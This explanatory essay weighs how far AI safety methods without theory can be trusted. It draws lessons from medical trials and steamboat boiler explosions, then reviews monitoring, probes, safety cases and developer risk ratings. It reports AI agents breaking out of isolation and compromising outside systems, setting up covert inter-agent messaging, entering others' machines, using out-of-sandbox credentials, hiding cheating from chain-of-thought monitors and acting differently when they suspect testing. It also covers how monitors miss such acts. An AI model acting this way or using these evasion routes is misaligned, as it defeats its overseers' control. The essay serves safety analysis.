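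Some treatments were extended to new groups of patients and then failed when tested in them. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although few trials had studied stroke patients. In a trial of about 2,500 such patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more adverse events. Two common antidepressants also did no better than a placebo for depression in people with Alzheimer's disease, perhaps because depression has different causes in these patients.

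Other practices did harm that the people using them could hardly have noticed. Ambulance crews used a machine to give steadier chest compressions than a tired paramedic can. In a trial, 3.1% of patients treated with the machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those who received compressions by hand. Because fewer than one patient in ten recovered this well with either method, a crew would need many years to detect the difference from its own cases.

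Herrera-Perez and colleagues warn that doctors are slow to abandon an established practice, even after a trial with clear results. The drug bevacizumab came off the market for advanced breast cancer faster than most. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for that use in 2008 under an accelerated programme and withdrew the approval in November 2011, after later studies found that it didn't help patients live longer.

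### Steam boilers

LeCun compared criticising deep learning to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, one of the founders of thermodynamics. But steam engines also killed people before engineers could explain why boilers burst. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed an estimated 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, according to figures cited in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

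Boilers are a counterexample to Gilbert's claim about earlier engineering, because people built and ran them without a sound science of how boilers failed. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that cold water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure.

In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, in what historians consider its first grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, the institute's team tested the theories of why boilers explode one by one, and blew up boilers in a quarry. They found that water in a boiler does not split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that adding water to an overheated boiler lowers the pressure. They also showed that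 a boiler can explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

The report appeared in the institute's journal and in a separate print run of only 500 copies, and confusion continued on the rivers. In 1849 a federal report with a print run of 10,000 copies reprinted long extracts from it.

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. The table gives simple averages of their yearly rates.

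| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 |
| 1830–1834 | 33 |
| 1835–1839 | 21 |
| 1840–1844 | 10 |
| 1845–1849 | 9 |
| 1850–1852 | 8 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 |

Most of the early improvement in steamboat boilers came before any effective regulation. Craftsmen made many small changes to boilers and their fittings, often without knowing the theory. One of the most important was a water pump that ran separately from the engine. Older pumps ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat docked, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Crews knew that low water was linked to explosions, but not why.

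Congress passed its first boiler safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded and killed 151 people. The law required inspections but set no standard for them, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect on explosions. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. It also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and let inspectors license engineers.

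The explosion rate in 1853 was less than a quarter of what Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend, and in 1860 it was still only 58% of the projected rate. Langlois and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the pressure tests. They also suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their statistical analysis measures only the effect of the laws.

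A scientific basis didn't guarantee success either. The Treasury Department introduced a safety guard under the 1852 law, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, a history thesis, describes it as an example of "scientific technology" that failed in service.

The law also didn't prevent the worst disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana* on the Mississippi in April 1865. The boat was carrying more than 2,000 people, over five times its legal number of passengers. A few days earlier, workers had spent about 30 hours replacing a bulging section of its boiler with a thinner plate. Budimir (2025), in *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*, puts the deaths at between 1,500 and more than 1,800.

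Factories, mills and railways had the same problem on land. In 1866, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began to combine boiler insurance with regular inspections. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (Scientific American, 1881) reports that the company's records for 1880 list 170 explosions across the country, with 259 deaths. In 1905, an old boiler that had been inspected three months earlier destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) quotes a newspaper's explanation that "there was no knowledge that it was not in good condition". A clean red-teaming result can likewise establish only that the testers know of no rare fault.

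Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1914. The code set basic rules, such as how to define a boiler's maximum working pressure, how far apart to place rows of rivets and how much steam a relief valve must release. By about 1970, boiler explosions had almost ceased in the United States, although pressures had risen from at most about 10 atmospheres in the 19th century to about 160 in modern power stations.

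Thomson credits better operation, steel, welding and inspection, and a better understanding of how metal fractures. Rules and pressure tests produced large gains before that understanding existed, but engineers could hardly have raised the pressure sixteenfold without it. Thermodynamics, the theory in LeCun's example, contributed less because it explains how much work an engine can get from heat, whereas boiler designers needed to know when a metal plate would crack.

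### Why some methods lasted

An engineer who added batch normalization to a network could see within one training run whether it helped. Doctors had no such quick check on hormone therapy after menopause, which they prescribed from the 1940s to delay diseases of ageing. By the 1990s it was among the most common prescriptions. Only large trials could show that its risks made it unsuitable for preventing chronic disease, because a doctor can't observe whether a patient would have had a heart attack without it.

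Boiler explosions were obvious, yet false theories about their causes lasted for decades. Engineers also needed repeated trials in which they could change one condition at a time, as the Franklin Institute did in its quarry and Santurkar and colleagues did by adding noise to networks with batch normalization. Such trials are easier to repeat when failures do little harm. A failed experiment with batch normalization wasted some computer time, and a weak boiler filled with cold water for its annual pressure test would leak or crack without killing anyone. The pressure test also gave a safety margin, since a boiler that holds at one and a half times its working pressure will normally hold at its working pressure.

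That inference holds only if conditions stay the same. It fails if the crew later patches the boiler with thinner metal or raises the pressure above the limit for more power. The stockings failed when doctors started using them for stroke patients. Batch normalization has similar limits, and engineers mostly chose other methods when they moved from image networks to transformers.

The last difference is whether people measured the outcome they wanted. Batch normalization improved training speed and accuracy on new images, which were the reasons for using it. The liver treatment improved tumour response, which was only a proxy for longer life. In RLHF, the reward model's score is also a proxy. Having people judge the finished model comes closer to measuring the desired outcome, at least for qualities that people can see.

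These features come from a few well-known cases, so they can help identify where trouble is likely but can't be used to estimate the probability of failure. A method that lacks them may still work, but years of use will provide little evidence that it does.

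## How far can methods without a theory be trusted on frontier systems?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and developers rely on several safety methods for them without a theory of why those methods work. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, survey the theory of language models and find that it lags far behind the engineering. They list mathematical bounds on safety guarantees among the open problems. In the meantime, the case for trusting these methods is an argument from experience:

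1. The method has worked so far.
2. If it had failed, someone would have noticed.
3. Future models and uses will be similar enough to past ones.
4. The method will therefore go on working.

People reasoned this way about aspirin from 1899, when it went on sale, until 1971, when John Vane explained how it relieves pain. They were right, so the lack of a theory doesn't defeat the argument, but it does mean that the argument depends entirely on its first three premises.

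### The case for trust

Anthropic made a strong version of the argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Researchers have to study highly capable models to learn which safety methods work, because some dangers may appear only in those models and some methods work only when a model is capable enough to use them. If capability grows in small steps, developers can find and fix each model's faults before they build the next one.

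Models' measured behaviour has also improved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, called Anthropic's Claude Mythos probably "the most apparently-aligned model ever" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Mythos*). Yudkowsky didn't find this reassuring, for reasons that concern the second premise.

The first premise, that a method has worked, is usually true of the conditions people have tried. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one rare answer, training improved the policy at β = 0.5 and ruined it at β = 0.1. A developer who had used only the stronger penalty would have seen only success. Companies also apply many methods to the same model, so its good behaviour doesn't show which methods produced it. Finding out would require training versions that each leave out one method, which is expensive for the largest models.

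People are less likely to notice a model's failures when they understand less of its work. Suppose a model makes 100 serious mistakes in a month and reviewers catch half of them. Its successor does harder work and makes 200, but reviewers understand less of it and catch only a fifth. The company records 40 mistakes instead of 50, so its safety record looks better even though the number of mistakes has doubled.

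In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking abilities. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they compromised its systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the agents had used an internal service for software packages as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. If the agents had put less strain on the service, they might have gone unnoticed for longer.

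Yudkowsky worries about failures that a model hides. He compares Mythos to a brilliant candidate for the civil service exams of imperial China, who would write outstanding essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. Predicting what an examiner wants takes ability, so a more capable model should score better on tests of its values even if its values are no better.

The strength of this objection depends on how often a seriously flawed model would pass its safety tests. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that a sound model passes 99% of the time. If a flawed model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 0.6%. If a flawed model would pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 9.2%.

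Researchers can measure this pass rate by building flawed models on purpose. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. They asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The experiment supports careful audits with full access but is discouraging for outside evaluators who can only chat with the model. It can't establish how hard it would be to find a flaw that nobody planted, or how well a more capable model would hide one.

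The third premise, similarity, is the least secure, because each generation of models does different work from the last. If a model makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 actions, a chatbot user would hardly ever see one, because a chatbot answer is roughly one action. But if the same model works as an agent for a day and takes 5,000 actions, the chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, assuming mistakes are independent. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has used 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem. If each of those took just one such action, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be about 63%.

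Long tasks also bring out new kinds of mistake. OpenAI describes a case in which a model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, began exploring other live machines, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents with a new monitoring system, the system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This shows that the new system works on known failures, but the second premise concerns unknown ones.

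annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, argues that problems involving memory, long tasks or groups of agents are hard to bring out in short tests, and suggests a compulsory waiting period that grows as models improve. Capability can also jump between versions. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the company's Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, as Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a company's own staff can use a model it never releases.

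The argument from experience works well for faults that are frequent, visible and easy to repair, such as a chatbot's tone or its tendency to refuse harmless requests. It works poorly for rare or hidden faults, because its second premise fails for them regardless of similarity.

### The case for distrust

Someone who doesn't know why a method works can't tell where it will stop working, except by going past that point. This hardly matters for a photo app, but with a system that could do irreversible harm, the first clear failure may come too late to learn from. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, and argues that even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is shouldn't wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover also thinks nobody has a mature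 science for locating the edge.

This argument relies heavily on theory, which has also been wrong about what happens in practice. Classical learning theory attributed a network's success on new examples to its limited capacity to memorise old ones. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. Their capacity was therefore far too large for the classical explanation, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when trained with real labels. An engineer who had insisted on a guarantee from that theory would have rejected a method that works. Theory has also been too pessimistic in alignment. For example, a KL estimator with the wrong gradient trained models about as well as the correct one.

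Worst cases may also never arise. The proof that RLHF can lose almost all achievable utility uses a population constructed for that purpose, and no one has found such a population among real users. But a worst case becomes more likely when something is searching for it. Reinforcement learning searches for responses that a reward model overrates, and attackers search for the jailbreak prompts that Wolf and colleagues proved to exist under their assumptions. Their theorem is therefore relevant even if ordinary users won't stumble on such a prompt.

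Waiting for theory also has drawbacks. Westover, who wants AI development to slow down now, concedes that a pause could last too long, delaying AI's benefits or letting an adversary build powerful AI first. Withholding an unproven safety method from a model that people already use does more immediate harm. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on some tasks, and waiting for proof that RLHF was sound would have left users with the worse model.

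Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate using a method from relying on it. A company can train a model with a method that has no theory behind it, because the training may help and seldom does much harm. The company needs far more evidence to cite the same method as the reason a dangerous model is safe to release. Both sides can accept using the method and still disagree about relying on it, mainly because they disagree about whether developers will get a warning they can recover from before a serious failure.

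### Proofs of safety and their critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed replacing the argument from experience with a proof. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

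The guarantee need only limit the probability of harm, and the paper grades possible world models, specifications and verifiers from weak to strong, so developers could begin with modest versions. The AI may remain a black box if a verifier checks each plan before the system acts on it. The best argument for the proposal is that it makes hidden assumptions explicit. Critics can dispute specific claims in a written world model, but when a developer says that a model passed its tests, they have to guess what would make the tests misleading.

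Critics reply that a proof only moves the doubt to the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a million according to the world model, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. If such an omission could make harm certain, the overall limit is about 1%, or 10,000 times the proven figure, and a better proof would not reduce that 1%.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that mathematicians prove statements about symbols, while the threats people worry about most involve physical and social systems that nobody can model precisely. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for example, we would need a far better model of the human body than biologists have. He also doubted that AI would make such proofs much easier in time to matter.

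Experience with verified software offers some support to both sides. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered, so testers could use the proofs to decide where to look for other bugs.

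Dickson's doubt about AI's help now looks weaker than the rest of his argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, but that theorem takes one line to state and mathematicians agree on what it means. No one has a comparable statement of what it means for an assistant not to harm its users, so the specification and the world model are now harder than the proof.

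The proposal is therefore most promising in areas where people can already write down both, such as software, cryptography or electricity grid control. For a general assistant that talks to people about anything, it is still a research programme, so developers need some other reason to trust their models today.

### Four methods in use

Training on written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). A model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trains on the revisions. It then judges pairs of answers by the same principles, and these judgments train a reward model. The method needs far fewer human labels for harmfulness than ordinary RLHF, and its principles, unlike the tastes of 40 contractors, are open to public criticism.

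In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested how far such documents determine a model's behaviour. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness and business efficiency, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of them. Some of this divergence is harmless, because companies want different things, but the researchers also found that strong disagreement between models was a good indicator of contradictions or gaps in the written rules. To justify relying on this method, a developer would have to show that the principles determine what the model does in cases the text doesn't mention, including cases where breaking them would earn more reward.

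OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, teaches a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. The company gives a model the policy, has it write out its reasoning, and keeps the examples that another model judges to follow the policy well. It then trains a model on those examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall the rules itself. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI adapted the method to discourage covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

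The improvement was large, but some serious failures remained, and the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the models' reasoning, covert actions became less common if it included that suspicion and more common if it didn't. Part of the measured improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. A justification needs evidence that the written reasoning causes the good behaviour, and that the model applies the policy equally when it expects not to be observed.

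Developers also use a second model to check for signs of misconduct in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor with access only to its actions and outputs. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The evidence is less favourable for easier tasks. That year Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

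These results fit together if models write out their reasoning mainly when a task requires it. A model can use a hint without written reasoning, but it can't carry out a complicated plan that way. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found support for this in 2025, when models struggled to evade monitors on tasks too hard to do without writing out the steps. Monitoring would then be most reliable for the elaborate schemes that people fear most. But this depends on the model, because a more capable one can do more without writing anything down. For each new model, developers would have to show that the harms they care about still require written reasoning and that training has not taught the model to disguise it. OpenAI now measures how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release, according to 日本時事新聞.

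Some detectors look for deception in a model's internal activations, so they don't depend on what it writes. Researchers record these activations while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 2025. Their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

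Deception may be so rare that most of a probe's alarms are false. If ten responses in a million are deceptive, a probe that catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged response in a thousand will be deceptive. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probes for detecting misuse performed poorly when the inputs changed from short texts to long ones. New designs did better, and the work led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. To justify trusting a probe for deception, researchers would have to show that it responds to deception itself and not to something that happened to accompany it in the training examples. That is difficult because they have few examples of a model deceiving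 people on its own initiative.

Testers can expose failures in monitors and probes by planting misconduct and counting how much they catch. An equivalent test of a training method is much harder to run, because what matters is how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

### OpenAI's safety cases

Developers who lack a theory can still make a structured argument for safety, which safety-critical industries call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies such as OpenAI and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide which risks are acceptable before anyone can judge the argument.

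Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main kinds of safety argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. For models more capable than people, a developer might instead rely on advice from other AI systems it has reason to trust. The first two arguments can hold even if the model has the worst intentions, but the argument from trust depends on what the model is inclined to do.

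OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

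OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and describes what the company does at each stage. 日本時事新聞 summarises its four layers of protection:

- alignment training
- security and isolation
- filters that block dangerous requests or actions
- monitoring, with people ready to intervene.

While a model is still in research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it believes alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

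An incident on September 20 gives some idea of how well the research layers work. An agent in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since introduced automatic stops when a monitor detects internet access, and a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes address the slowest part of the response, which was stopping the job, but they don't speed up detection, and software can do a lot in 15 minutes.

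Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. If each of four layers misses one dangerous action in ten, and the misses are independent, all four miss one in 10,000. But if one dangerous action in a hundred has a feature that defeats every layer, the overall miss rate is about one in a hundred. The July breakout had a shared cause of this kind, since the same package service let the agents reach both each other and the internet. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break the isolation, which is a good way to look for such weaknesses if the models try as hard as they can.

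The research-stage argument is therefore about controls on a model in a closed environment that OpenAI monitors. Experience supports this kind of claim best, because engineers can attack the controls repeatedly and see whether they hold. These tests provide little evidence about the model once it leaves that environment. OpenAI then has to argue that the model itself is trustworthy, which depends more on methods without a theory.

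Westover objects to using safety cases to decide whether development may continue. He argues that no one knows, even in principle, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so these decisions will rest on unprincipled judgment, and companies under pressure will continue with a stamp of approval. This is a fair criticism of using a safety case as a permit, but it has less force when the safety case is a working document, because a company writing one has to state the assumption that an incident like July's would contradict.

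### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from alignment failures to "low" by the time it released Fable 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It kept that rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

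Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which mainly covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, gives the reasoning behind the rating. It uses all three main kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. The report argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that known misalignment (unwanted tendencies Anthropic has already found) would do little expected harm. It considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

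Anthropic is less confident in the safeguards against unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does. Its report calls it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe, so the case depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It says two of these make the problem unlikely and two make it only somewhat unlikely.

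Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose the odds that a model has the problem start out even, and each piece of evidence favours its absence by three to one. If the pieces are independent, the odds against the problem become 81 to one and its chance falls to 1.2%, but if they all repeat the same observation, the chance is still 25%. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current one overlap to some degree, because both would miss a flaw that Anthropic's tests can't detect. The report lists unnoticed test awareness and sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

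The Mythos 5.2 system card updates this assessment instead of starting again, so it relies on the new model being similar to the old ones. Some of the new evidence is encouraging. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in tests in a deliberately weakened isolated environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

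A rate of 3.1% is much too high to support a claim that the model stays within its limits. An agent that made independent choices in a hundred such situations would have about a 96% chance of overstepping at least once. The "low" rating has to mean that these oversteps would rarely lead to catastrophe, because most are minor and monitoring would catch the worst. The rating applies to one model with Anthropic's current safeguards. It would not carry over to the same model without monitoring, or to a successor better able to hide what it does.

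Outside readers have to take part of this judgment on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk remains low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he describes Anthropic's risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, but he disputes Anthropic's decision on the separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The rating would be easier to check if Anthropic stated in advance which test results or incidents would raise it to the next level.
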